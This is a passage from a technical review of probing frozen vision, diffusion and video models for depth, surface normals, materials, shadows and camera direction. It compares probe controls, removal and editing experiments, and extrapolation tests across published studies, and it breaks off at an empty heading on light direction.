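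For depth, the team shifted the whole MiDaS map in the same way and filled the gap at the edges with the nearest values. They edited all 16 self-attention layers in only the first three steps. The median RMSE between the new picture's depth map and the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture's depth map.

The edits removed about 43% of the missing overlap for objects and 38% of the error for depth. An edit that merely damaged the picture would be unlikely to do either, because the new picture had to match a particular map. Rewriting information is therefore a more convincing test than deleting it, since deletion is often expected only to worsen performance.

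The causal claim about salient objects is nevertheless better supported than the one about depth. In the salient-object experiment, the edit changed the object's position, and both the probe and the score measured that position. The depth edit also changed positions within the frame. If the network represented only the outline of a dog against its background, moving the dog would also move the near region of the depth map, and the depth error would fall even without a separate representation of distance.

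A better test would change the distances without changing the outlines. Chen and colleagues came closest when they inserted a second object into the depth map and gradually increased its distance. A new object appeared in the right place in the picture and seemed to move farther away, sometimes becoming blurred. But they also shrank the object in the map by hand to respect perspective, so it may have looked smaller in the picture only because its outline was smaller. They had to edit each map individually, and they show examples but no scores.

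Even the object result doesn't show exactly which information the network used. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) finds that probes give weight to features that merely correlate with the property, even under conditions that strongly favour learning the property alone. The editing method adds to this uncertainty. With a linear probe, plain gradient steps would change a cell's activations only along the probe's direction. Chen and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that takes steps of roughly equal size in every channel, including channels that hardly affect the probe. If the probe's weights follow a bell curve, the resulting edit has a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the probe's direction. Ding's edits of viewing direction changed the objects in the picture but not the viewpoint, so an edit can affect something other than the property a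 probe reads.

### Removing what a probe reads

Rewriting activations tests whether changing them is enough to change the output, but testing whether the network needs the information requires removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the activations, projected out the classifier's directions, and repeated this with new classifiers trained on what remained until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

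Removing information about parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe could also identify where phrases start with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing this information left BERT's accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. When the experimenters hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing the phrase information reduced accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much removing it reduced BERT's accuracy.

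To show that a network uses depth, removing the depth information has to worsen its performance on its own task. Sanghavi removed the depth probe's direction from the vision transformer's activations at layer 8, and the probe's error rose from 0.0875 to 0.1601. Removing a random direction left the error at 0.0874. The rise is almost guaranteed, because the probe's output depends only on the removed direction, and without it the probe predicts the same depth for every patch. The control result is also unsurprising, since a random direction in 768 dimensions barely overlaps with the probe's. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment does not show that the network uses depth to classify images.

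The equivalent experiment for Stable Diffusion would remove every direction from which a linear probe can read depth, then check whether new pictures still have consistent perspective and overlap. It would have to remove these directions at many layers at once. When Sanghavi changed only the depth component at layer 8, the probe at layer 9 registered 76% of the change and the probe at layer 12 only 18%, which suggests that later layers partly recompute depth from other information.

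### The same controls in decomposition tests

Most of these controls have a counterpart in tests that obtain maps from a model.

| Control for a probe | Counterpart in a decomposition test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Search for offsets in a generator with random weights, or score the unprocessed picture as if it were the albedo map | Zhang and colleagues scored the unchanged photograph for relighting, but not for albedo |
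| Control task | Search for an offset that gives each kind of object an arbitrary grey level | Bhattad and colleagues tried only to swap the halves of the picture |
| Equally tuned readout of the model's own estimate | Fit the comparison networks to the same reference maps as the offset | Bhattad and colleagues compared StyleGAN with networks that had no such fitting |
| Removal of information | Delete one part of the code and check that only the matching property disappears | Zhang and colleagues removed the lighting code's effect |

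The untrained baseline transfers least well because a generator with random weights does not produce images of rooms, so the network that guides the search would have nothing sensible to label. The unprocessed picture is a more useful baseline for albedo because it shows how much of the score a model could get by returning its input unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues' removal step transfers better. They switch off the lighting code, which is close to amnesic probing, but they can do this without training a probe to find the information only because they built the network with a separate lighting code. In StyleGAN or Stable Diffusion, an experimenter must first find the directions that encode lighting, and any error in finding them affects the test.

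## Comparing many frozen models on geometry, materials and shadows

Chen and colleagues' depth error of 0.47 was hard to judge partly because they probed only one trained generator. Training the same kind of probe on many frozen models allows their scores to be compared, and researchers who do this have also tested for materials, shadows and camera motion. Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 do well on most properties of a single picture, and the best video generators rival a model trained on 3D data. But the models' ranking depends heavily on how researchers read their features, and very few of these studies test anything about light.

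### Yes-or-no questions about two regions

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) turned seven properties of a scene into yes-or-no questions about two marked regions of a photograph, A and B. The shadow question is whether a shadow belongs to a given object, and in the "no" pairs it belongs to another object. The occlusion question is whether A and B are parts of one object with something else in front of it.

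For each region, they averaged a model's features over the region's pixels, which gives two vectors, v_A and v_B. A linear classifier answers yes if

w · v + b > 0

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. For support and depth, where swapping the regions changes the answer, v is v_A − v_B. For the other questions it is |v_A − v_B|, the size of the difference in each channel. The team trained on pairs from 400 photographs per question and used another 100 to choose each model's best layer. For Stable Diffusion they also chose how much noise to add to the photograph.

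The table gives scores on new photographs. Each score is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50. OpenCLIP is an openly released version of CLIP, DINOv1 is DINOv2's predecessor, and VQGAN is an older generator.

| Question | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 91.8 |
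| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 81.3 |
| Are they an object and its shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one occluded object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| Are they the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 65.5 |

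Depth order, shared planes, shadows and support were easy to read from the best models, while material and occlusion were harder. Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 beat the other three models on every question. Five of the seven differences between these two are under one point, and the paper reports no error bars, so only Stable Diffusion's lead on planes looks meaningful.

Some of the high scores may come from simple cues. Zhan and colleagues used a depth pair only if one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and in a photograph of a room the lower region is usually nearer. A shadow usually lies next to its object. Even VQGAN scored about 90 on the depth and shadow questions. The only baseline was guessing, so it would be useful to add a classifier that receives only the positions of the two regions.

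A model can get a low score on a property it represents, because of the classifier's form. Suppose three of a model's channels held the surface normal exactly, so that a floor is (0, 1, 0), a ceiling (0, −1, 0), and two facing walls (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The classifier should give a positive score to perpendicular surfaces and a negative score to others. For the floor and a wall, which are perpendicular, |v_A − v_B| is (1, 1, 0). For the floor and the ceiling it is (0, 2, 0), and for the two walls (2, 0, 0), and neither of these pairs is perpendicular. But (1, 1, 0) is halfway between the other two vectors, so a linear classifier gives it the average of their scores, which cannot be positive if both are negative. A model with perfect normals in this form would therefore fail the test. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier may be too simple for the properties with low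 scores.

### Good depth, poor matching

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (usually called Probe3D), El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) set two requirements for a model that represents a scene in three dimensions. Its features should encode the visible surface and stay consistent when the camera moves.

To test the first requirement, they trained probes for depth and normals. They saw no reason why a network should encode 3D properties linearly, so each probe was a small convolutional network that combines features from several layers. The test of the second requirement needed no training. They matched each point in one picture of a scene to the point with the most similar features in another picture of the same scene, then kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches. The score is the percentage of these matches that land close to the right place.

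The table shows results for rooms. Each model's matching scores come from the layer that did best on small camera movements. DeiT III learned to classify images, and SAM learned to outline objects.

| Model | Depth error, metres | Normals within 11.25° | Matches, camera turned under 15° | Matches, camera turned over 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.33 | 62.0% | 47.1% | 8.4% |
| DeiT III | 0.42 | 39.6% | 38.3% | 7.2% |
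| Stable Diffusion | 0.48 | 58.3% | 66.4% | 8.4% |
| MiDaS | 0.53 | 49.6% | 56.4% | 13.9% |
| SAM | 0.57 | 46.4% | 55.3% | 9.4% |
| MAE | 0.66 | 44.6% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| CLIP | 0.95 | 28.9% | 10.5% | 4.4% |

DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion give good normals and fairly good depth, but fewer than a tenth of their matches are right when the viewpoint changes a lot. Any method would do worse as the views diverge, but Stable Diffusion also falls from first place to the middle of the ranking, which suggests that its matches depended on the two pictures looking alike.

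A model can predict depth well but match points across views poorly, because depth and normals are relative to the camera. Suppose the corner of a table is 2 metres from the first camera and 3 metres from the second. If the model's features encoded only distance, the corner would match whatever was 2 metres from the second camera. The model would score perfectly on depth and fail at matching. Normals change too, because a camera rotation R turns a normal n into Rn. To match a point across views, features need to encode something that stays the same, such as the point's place in the room or the part of the object it belongs to.

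Stable Diffusion seems to match points by object part and position in the picture. El Banani and colleagues found that, on chairs, it mostly confused one seat corner with another, or one leg with another. A feature for "chair leg on the right" works until the camera moves round the chair and a different leg is on the right. Across all the models, scores on the single-picture tasks correlated strongly with each other (above 0.82) but much less with scores on matching points after large changes in viewpoint.

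El Banani and colleagues conclude that current models are consistent within a view but not in 3D. Poor matching across views is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a model could represent geometry accurately in the camera's coordinates and convert it when needed. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) tests this more directly with a probe that receives several views and must predict all the surface normals in a shared coordinate system. The paper argues that the probe only reads out geometry already in the frozen features, but the probe can compare the views itself, so it might learn part of the alignment.

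### Video generators and models trained on 3D data

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, measured how much of this alignment a probe can do alone. They froze several video models and trained the same readout on each, using four frames from every clip. The readout is a small transformer whose four blocks mix information first within each frame and then between frames. It has three outputs:

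- a point map, which gives the 3D coordinates of each pixel in the first frame's coordinate system
- a depth map for each frame
- the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the first frame.

To get features from a video generator, the researchers added noise to the clip, ran one denoising step and recorded the activations of a chosen layer. The labels came from VGGT, a network trained to reconstruct scenes, which took every frame of the clip as input.

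Fast3R and DINOv2 served as reference points. Fast3R learned from 3D data to predict point maps, which is also the readout's task. DINOv2 processed each frame separately, so any alignment between its frames had to come from the readout. In the table, lower errors are better, and the pose score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Objects, point error | Objects, depth error | Scenes, point error | Scenes, depth error | Scenes, pose score |
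|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |
| WAN2.1-14B (generator) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (generator) | 0.391 | 0.196 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| V-JEPA (self-supervised encoder) | 0.439 | 0.214 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX (generator) | 0.485 | 0.231 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether (CogVideoX fine-tuned for 3D) | 0.501 | 0.249 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
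| DINOv2, frame by frame | 0.559 | 0.209 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |

WAN2.1-14B came second to Fast3R on videos of single objects and beat it on larger scenes. Fast3R's training data included the object dataset but not the scene dataset, which probably explains part of the reversal. Even so, the readout recovered geometry about as well from WAN2.1-14B, a generator trained only on video, as from Fast3R, a specialist. Fine-tuning for 3D did not consistently help, since Aether beat CogVideoX on scenes but did slightly worse on objects.

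DINOv2 processed each frame separately, but it still reached a pose score of 0.508 on object videos, where the camera circles the object, against 0.736 for WAN2.1. The readout must therefore have learned a good deal about camera motion by itself. On scenes, DINOv2 scored only 0.245, so the video models' high scores there are better evidence about the models themselves. DINOv2 had lower depth errors than V-JEPA, CogVideoX and Aether on both datasets, so a study that tested only depth would have ranked it above all three.

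Huang and colleagues also repeated the matching test and got the opposite result to Probe3D's. DINOv2 was among the best at matching points between frames of the object videos but had the worst point maps. They suggest that added noise and information about motion make a video generator's features for the same point differ between frames, even when a readout can recover the geometry. Matching is therefore a poor substitute for a direct test of geometry, particularly when comparing models of different types.

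### Language models, video models and a controlled experiment

*Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used similar readouts to probe eight video generators and ten vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The vision-language models were much better at naming the objects in a video, with a mean average precision of 92.1% against 69.9%. They were also better at grouping the pixels of each object across views. The generators were better at geometry, with an average point error of 0.152 against 0.223 and a pose score of 0.527 against 0.330. Combining the features of one model of each type preserved nearly all the strengths of both.

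WAN2.1-14B again did best on geometry, but this is only partly independent confirmation, because Shen and colleagues took their scenes and VGGT labels from the same sources as Huang and colleagues. The generators also received all 76 frames of a clip, while the language models received only 20, so some of the generators' advantage may come from the extra views.

Nearly all these studies compare published models that differ in training data, size and design at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the training task. In *Less Decoder is More Encoder*, Anthony, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time. They trained an encoder and a decoder to predict what a scene looks like from a new camera position, and varied how far information could travel across the picture inside the decoder. As they widened this range from a single patch to the whole picture, the predictions improved,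 but the frozen encoder became worse at matching points and estimating camera poses. Their explanation is that a powerful decoder can fill in the new view using patterns it has learned, so the encoder doesn't have to describe the scene precisely. Two models with the same training task and data can therefore rank differently on geometry because of a difference in their decoders, which testers discard.

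### What moves a model up or down

The choice of layer can change how models rank. In Probe3D, Stable Diffusion's score for matching points between two views of a room separated by a small camera turn was 10.2%, 66.4%, 60.4% and 14.4% at four successive stages of its decoder. It ranks first among the study's ten main models at its best stage, but would rank seventh if every model were scored at its last stage. Huang and colleagues found that middle layers and a little noise worked best for every video generator they tested.

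The size of the readout has affected the gaps between models more than their order. When Huang and colleagues halved the width of their readout and retested four models, the order stayed the same on scenes, but WAN2.1's lead over Fast3R in point error shrank from 24% to 15%. Shen and colleagues varied the depth of their readout from one to six layers and also found a stable order among four models. Neither group included a linear readout in these checks, so the results do not show that the order would be the same under Zhan and colleagues' protocol.

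Results also depend on the task. OpenCLIP scored 99.2 on depth order in Zhan and colleagues' tests, while El Banani and colleagues found CLIP the worst of their main models on depth. Zhan and colleagues used a much larger network, but size is probably not the main reason for the difference, since a larger CLIP had practically the same depth error in Probe3D as a smaller one. Putting two regions in order is far easier than giving a distance in metres for every pixel. El Banani and colleagues say that CLIP's depth maps reflect rough expectations, such as that the floor is close, and these would put many pairs of regions in the right order.

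Resolution has had less attention. At the same image size, a model that uses 14-pixel patches, as DINOv2 does, has about 31% more patches than one that uses 16-pixel patches. This should help with thin objects such as chair legs. Shen and colleagues say their comparison depends on resolution, among other choices, but they do not measure its effect.

Labels and training data can favour particular models. Labels generated by VGGT are pseudo-ground truth, so a model can also score higher by matching VGGT's errors. DINOv2 may have an advantage in Probe3D's depth test because its developers selected its training pictures using several existing datasets, including NYUv2, the dataset of rooms used in that test.

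### From a ranking to a claim about one model

A model may rank low on depth even though it computes depth. MiDaS is a depth estimator, yet in Probe3D its depth error was higher than that of DeiT III, which learned only to classify images. The probe used features from the main network inside MiDaS and replaced the final part that turns them into depth. It also had to predict depth in metres, whereas MiDaS had learned relative depth. The score reflects how easily one particular probe can extract depth from the features.

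A high rank can also mislead. El Banani and colleagues combine their results into a rating from 0 to 1 and warn that a rating of 1 means only that a model did better than the others. None of the three main studies includes an untrained network, a control task or an intervention, so a high score may be due in large part to the readout and does not show that the model uses the geometry.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured how high an untrained network can score. They drew cartoon scenes with people and animals at known positions, and trained a probe on DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, that explained 88% of the variance in these positions. An untrained copy of the network reached 33% with the same settings and 66% with better-tuned ones. The mathematics of random features predicts this, because a weighted sum of enough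 random functions of a picture can usually approximate any smooth property of the picture.

They therefore also ran the prediction backwards, from the positions z to the features f, and computed the share of the features' variance that the positions explain:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

where E is the average over pictures, and W and μ are the best-fitting linear map and constant. Suppose a model has two channels, one that equals an object's depth and has variance 1, and an unrelated one with variance 9. A probe reads depth perfectly, but depth explains only 1 / (1 + 9) = 10% of the features' variance.

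For DINOv3 the backward score was 0.18, against 0.02 for the untrained copy. Training had clearly made position more prominent, though most of the variance came from something else. The probe's score and the backward score can also rank models in opposite orders. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the probe's score rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the backward score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Kutluozen and colleagues say that a low backward score does not rule out other kinds of structure, such as position encoded along a curve. A network could also depend on a direction with little variance, so the backward score can't replace an intervention.

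### The shortage of lighting probes

Few studies probe frozen encoders for albedo, shading or light direction. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, tests local features on tasks including segmentation, depth, 3D matching, object discovery and tracking, but none of its local-feature tests concerns lighting. Only one of Zhan and colleagues' seven questions involves lighting. To answer it, a model must match shadows to objects, which it can often do without knowing where the light is. DINOv2 scored 95.8 on this question, though its features change little with the lighting.

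Their material question uses 46 categories such as wood, glass and fabric, so it does not test albedo either. A white door and a dark table can both be wood, and white paper and white paint are different materials with nearly the same albedo.

One likely reason for the shortage is that geometry labels are easier to get. Depth cameras and networks such as VGGT supply many of them, while measured albedo exists for only a few hundred surfaces. Researchers who want albedo usually train a model to produce it. For instance, Corbi and colleagues train the denoising network of Stable Diffusion XL on known albedo, with a shading map as an extra input. When the true shading is unknown, another model has to estimate it. Good results from such a system do not show what the original network's features contained.

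Existing data would allow at least two lighting probes. For albedo, Zhan and colleagues' classifier could use the human judgements in Intrinsic Images in the Wild almost unchanged, especially those on pairs where a shadow makes the paler surface look darker. For light direction, a tester could train a probe to identify the flash direction from a frozen model's features in some rooms of the MIT multi-illumination dataset, then compare its score in other rooms with that of a classifier that sees only a small, blurred copy of each photograph.

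## Probes tested outside the camera positions they were fitted on

Comparisons of frozen models rarely include a baseline that uses a few obvious measurements of the image instead of the models' features. Ding includes one for a single property, the direction from which the camera views two objects. At camera positions like those used for fitting, a decoder given only the measured shapes of the objects and their shadows is about as accurate as probes on eight frozen models. Outside that range, the decoder fails, but the probes on seven of the models still work.

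### Two spheres at fixed pixels

Each of the main scenes contains a red sphere and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, with one fixed lamp and cast shadows. The renderer adjusts the camera's aim and zoom at every position so that the centres of the two spheres always fall on the same two pixels. Otherwise, a probe could predict the camera's direction from where the spheres appear in the picture. The spheres' apparent sizes, the shading, the shadows and the floor's appearance still change as the camera moves.

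The probes have to recover the viewing direction α, the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and the perpendicular to the line joining the spheres. This angle is 0° when the camera looks straight at the pair from the front and 180° from behind.

The eight models are four diffusion models (PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), DiT-XL/2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5) and four encoders (DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP). For each sphere, Ding averages a layer's activations over a small square at the sphere's centre, which stays inside its outline in every view. A linear readout then predicts cos α and sin α from the two averages, because predicting the angle itself would treat 1° and 359° as far apart. Random guessing gives a mean error of 90°, and a larger error means the predictions tend to point away from the true direction.

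The rival decoder is a small neural network, so it can learn nonlinear relations that a linear readout cannot. It receives no activations, only the position and area of each sphere's outline and the area, offset and spread of each shadow.

### Errors within and outside coverage

The 48 scenes differ in the size and spacing of their two spheres. Ding fitted the readouts on 33 scenes, used 7 to choose layers and settings, and kept 8 for testing. In the fitting scenes, the camera moved along six circles that pass through both spheres when seen from above. In the main test, it moved along four ellipses around the pair. The circles reach the far side of the pair only at short range, so parts of the ellipses lie where the camera never went in the fitting scenes.

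A test view is within coverage if its camera is less than 0.25 sphere separations from the nearest training camera, and outside coverage if it is at least 0.5 separations away. This gives 200 views within coverage and 203 outside. The table shows mean errors in degrees on the test scenes.

| Source of the readout | Training circles | Ellipses, within coverage | Ellipses, outside coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
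| MAE | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| PixArt-α | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| CLIP | 2.7 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| SD3 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Measured spheres and shadows | 3.6 | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| PixArt-α's input, before its first block | 28.9 | 30.6 | 92.1 |

When a probe is tested within the range of camera positions it was fitted on, an error of 2° is no evidence that the model represents direction, because the measurements alone give an error of 2.4°. Outside that range, the model's error is easy to tell apart from the error the measurements alone give, even for SD3.

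A decoder that relies on measurements such as apparent size can go wrong when the camera's distance changes. Suppose a camera stands 30° away from the perpendicular to the line joining two spheres, ignoring its height. If its distance from their midpoint equals the separation between them, the squared distances to the spheres are 1.75 and 0.75 in units of the separation squared, and the nearer sphere covers about 2.3 times the area of the other. At twice that distance, they are 5.25 and 3.25, and the ratio of areas is only 1.6. A decoder fitted at the shorter distance would convert that ratio to a direction of 17° instead of 30°.

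Someone who knew the equations of perspective could correct the rival's measurements for distance, so its failure does not show that they lack the information. The result concerns the form of the information. In seven models, a simple rule fitted on activations from some cameras carries over to others, while a rule fitted on outlines and shadows does not. The rival's measurements also do not include the floor's pattern or the shading on the spheres, whereas activations at the spheres can contain information from the whole picture. A rival with those measurements might extrapolate better.

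The error also depends on how the camera position changes. When Ding fitted on small circles and tested on large ones, the rival's error was 5.6° and PixArt-α's was 8.4°. When Ding fitted on large circles and tested on small ones, the rival's error was 13.5° and PixArt-α's was 8.9°. In the main test, every view outside coverage has a camera elevation (height measured as an angle) that no training view from a similar direction had, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a new position from that of a new elevation. The models' pretraining may also have included such viewpoints, in which case only the readout is extrapolating.

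Earlier work suggested that performance would drop outside the fitted range. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) tested many models on new values between familiar ones, new combinations of familiar values, and values beyond the familiar range. No model succeeded at all three. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well frozen encoders could label the parts of pictures of real objects from unseen camera angles. All the encoders did worse at these angles, but the DINO family's performance dropped the least.

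A baseline also has to be tested under the new conditions. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same layouts in two visual styles, fitted a position probe on one style and tested it on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for a copy with random weights, so the gap between the trained and random networks did not shrink. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison by probing networks that predict fluid flow, using simulations with settings outside the training range. In a two-dimensional turbulent layer, the best network's features gave a correlation of 0.83 with the fluid's internal energy, compared with 0.32 for a linear probe on the raw input.

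### One plane for every scene

A readout can succeed however a model arranges the information, so Ding also tested for a particular arrangement. Take the difference between the two spheres' average activations, and subtract its mean over all the views on one camera path. This removes whatever stays constant along the path, such as the colour of the spheres. Call the result h̃ and fit

h̃(α) ≈ W u(α), where u(α) = (cos α, sin α)

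The two columns of the matrix W are directions in activation space that together span a plane. As the camera circles the pair, W u(α) traces a closed curve in that plane. The same W must work for every scene, much as a single offset worked for all of StyleGAN's rooms.

In PixArt-α, the plane explains 71% of the variance of h̃ in the test scenes. This share is 30% at the network's input, 42% at the fifth block and 71% at the sixth. Shuffling the direction labels reduces it to 0, and giving each view of a scene fresh noise instead of the same noise reduces it to 34%. If the mean is not subtracted, the plane explains only 14%, because most of the variance comes from differences between scenes.

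The other models also have shared planes, from 41% in SigLIP to 87% in SD3. SD3 has the strongest plane but extrapolates worst, while MAE, at 53%, has the lowest error outside coverage. Ding chose the layers for the two tests separately, so these results are compatible, but a strong plane in one layer does not guarantee that a readout will extrapolate.

A plane within a single scene is expected, because any feature that changes smoothly as the camera completes a circle will contain some cos α and sin α. This doesn't explain why the plane is the same across scenes. Even a shared plane doesn't establish that the model represents angle abstractly, as Ding points out, since an image cue that varied with direction in the same way in every scene would also produce one.

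The plane is at least partly preserved under several changes to the scene. Ding measured the overlap between the plane for the original spheres and the plane for altered scenes, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.90 when the lamp's position varied, 0.98 when the floor varied, and only 0.48 when the colours varied. Even so, the original plane explained the recoloured scenes almost as well as their own plane did (51% against 52%). Two random planes in a thousand-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.002, so 0.48 is still a substantial match, although the plane did change.

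### Carrying direction without controlling the view

To test whether PixArt-α uses the plane, Ding edited the block 6 activations at the spheres only. The first edit set the activations' coordinates in the plane to their training average, which removes the plane's information about direction. Ding then tested whether decoders fitted on unedited activations could recover α at later blocks.

| Edit at block 6 | Share of the spheres' feature variance in the edited directions | Error at block 7 | Error at the last block | Change in predicted noise |
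|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Remove the plane | 31% | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Remove the two strongest other directions | 16% | 8.3° | 8.0° | 8.91 |
| Remove six strong other directions | 34% | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |

Removing the plane damages later information about direction far more than removing other directions with as much variance, so the plane carries direction onwards through the network. But a transformer block adds its result to the features it receives, so a decoder at block 7 may only be detecting information already present after block 6. The rise to 36.6° would occur even if block 7 computed nothing from the plane. The last column is better evidence about whether the model uses the plane, and it is evidence against. Removing the plane changes the model's output, its noise prediction, less than half as much as removing two other directions with half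 the variance.

A second edit moved the coordinates to those of the opposite direction. At block 7, the decoded angle was about 90° from both the old and new directions. By the last block, it had mostly returned to the old direction. An equally large shift in a random plane also raised the error at block 7, to 27°, so some of the disturbance comes from the size of the edit.

Ding then tried to turn the camera in generated pictures. The method first finds noise from which PixArt-α regenerates a given render, then repeats the generation while holding the plane's coordinates at a new direction through blocks 2 to 12. Without any edit, the model reproduced only 8 of 16 renders faithfully, and the results cover those 8. When the requested turn was 90°, the view moved 1.9° on average and 7.2° at most. When it was 180°, the view moved at most 4.5°. A real 90° turn would typically change the ratio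 of the two spheres' areas to 39% of its original value, but in the edited pictures the ratio rose by about 7%. The edits changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the ground texture instead.

Another attempt adjusted the picture during generation until the readout gave the requested direction. The readout could get within 10° of the target while the viewpoint stayed the same and the spheres changed colour. The readout uses only the spheres, and recolouring them was the easiest way to change its value, so they received 42% of the adjustment despite filling 5% of the latent code.

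These failures leave open whether PixArt-α represents the viewpoint somewhere else. Perspective shows in the floor, background and shadows, which the first method never edited. Chen and colleagues' depth edits covered the whole frame. *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) also applies a displacement to the whole frame during generation, which moves the camera in several video models without further training. An experimenter could fit separate planes for the floor and background of Ding's scenes and edit all of them together. But edits to a whole map can also fail. *DiffusionBrowser* (2025) steers a video model by changing intrinsic maps decoded from its features, and lists large geometry changes, such as deleting half of a depth map, among its main failures.

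Researchers have often inferred that a model uses information because a probe can easily decode it, but PixArt-α shows that this inference is unsafe. *AC3D* (2024) found that a linear probe could read the camera's path from a video diffusion transformer. Because one block stored the path so cleanly, the paper inferred that the model was using it to build other representations, which may be true of that model. A model's written answers can also be less accurate than what a probe reads from its features. On photographs of hands, Shkolnikov (2026) read finger angles from the features of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a mean error of 7.3°, while the model's best written answers were off by 20.0°.

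### Cylinders, patterned floors and scanned objects

The extrapolation result is strongest for spheres, which look much the same from every side. With cylinders, PixArt-α's error rises from 3.0° within coverage to 67.8° outside it, and DINOv2's from 1.2° to 54.6°. Readouts from both models also fail with cubes whose faces line up with the pair. The visible top of a cylinder and the visible faces of such a cube are reliable cues to direction among the training cameras, but they also change with camera elevation, and the elevations outside coverage are new. When the cubes' orientation relative to the pair varies from scene to scene, this cue is no longer reliable during fitting, and PixArt-α's error outside coverage is only 9.8°. So a readout may fail because an easier cue was available during fitting, even though the model's features still partly encode the plane.

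Varying the floor raised PixArt-α's error to 39.8° and DINOv2's to 16.7° at camera positions outside those used for fitting, even though the plane stayed stable. When shapes, colours, floors and lamps all varied, the errors were 58.5° and 34.3°. Quadrupling the number of training scenes by adding new appearances halved PixArt-α's error on the training circles, but reduced it only from 35.9° to 32.0° on the ellipses, averaged over all views.

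The hardest test uses scans of real household objects under realistic lighting. No model has a single plane that works for all the scenes. Within one scene, a plane still explains about a quarter of PixArt-α's variance, but the plane differs from one pair of objects to the next. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MAE nevertheless have errors of only about 14° and 22° outside the camera positions used for fitting, against 42° for the baseline that uses measured outlines. That baseline is no longer strong in this test. Its error is 49° even within the fitted positions, because measured outlines are of little use when every object has a different shape. The absolute errors are therefore better evidence for the two models than the comparison with the baseline.

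These figures all come from eight test scenes. The 95% interval for the rival's 63° is 46° to 78°, well outside the range of the models' errors on spheres. Smaller differences, such as those behind the ranking of the seven successful models, are not worth interpreting.

### The same baseline for depth and albedo

A readout, whether from a probe or a decomposition test, should beat a decoder of simple image measurements under conditions that neither was fitted on. Depth is the most obvious place to start. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, found that the depth network MonoDepth estimated the distance of obstacles from their vertical position in the picture and did not use their apparent size. It only partly corrected for a tilted camera. The decoder compared with a depth probe, or with StyleGAN's depth offset, could therefore be given each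 pixel's height in the frame and the kind of object there. The readout and the decoder would then both have to predict depth for tilted cameras, or for objects on tables and shelves. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses rendered scenes that suit this test, because in some of them the size or vertical position of two objects suggests the wrong depth order.

For albedo, a photograph corrected for gradual changes in brightness would be a stronger baseline than the unprocessed photograph. The tester would set any threshold or scale under one group of lights, then compare the corrected photograph with the model's albedo map under a different group.

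### A proposed test for light direction

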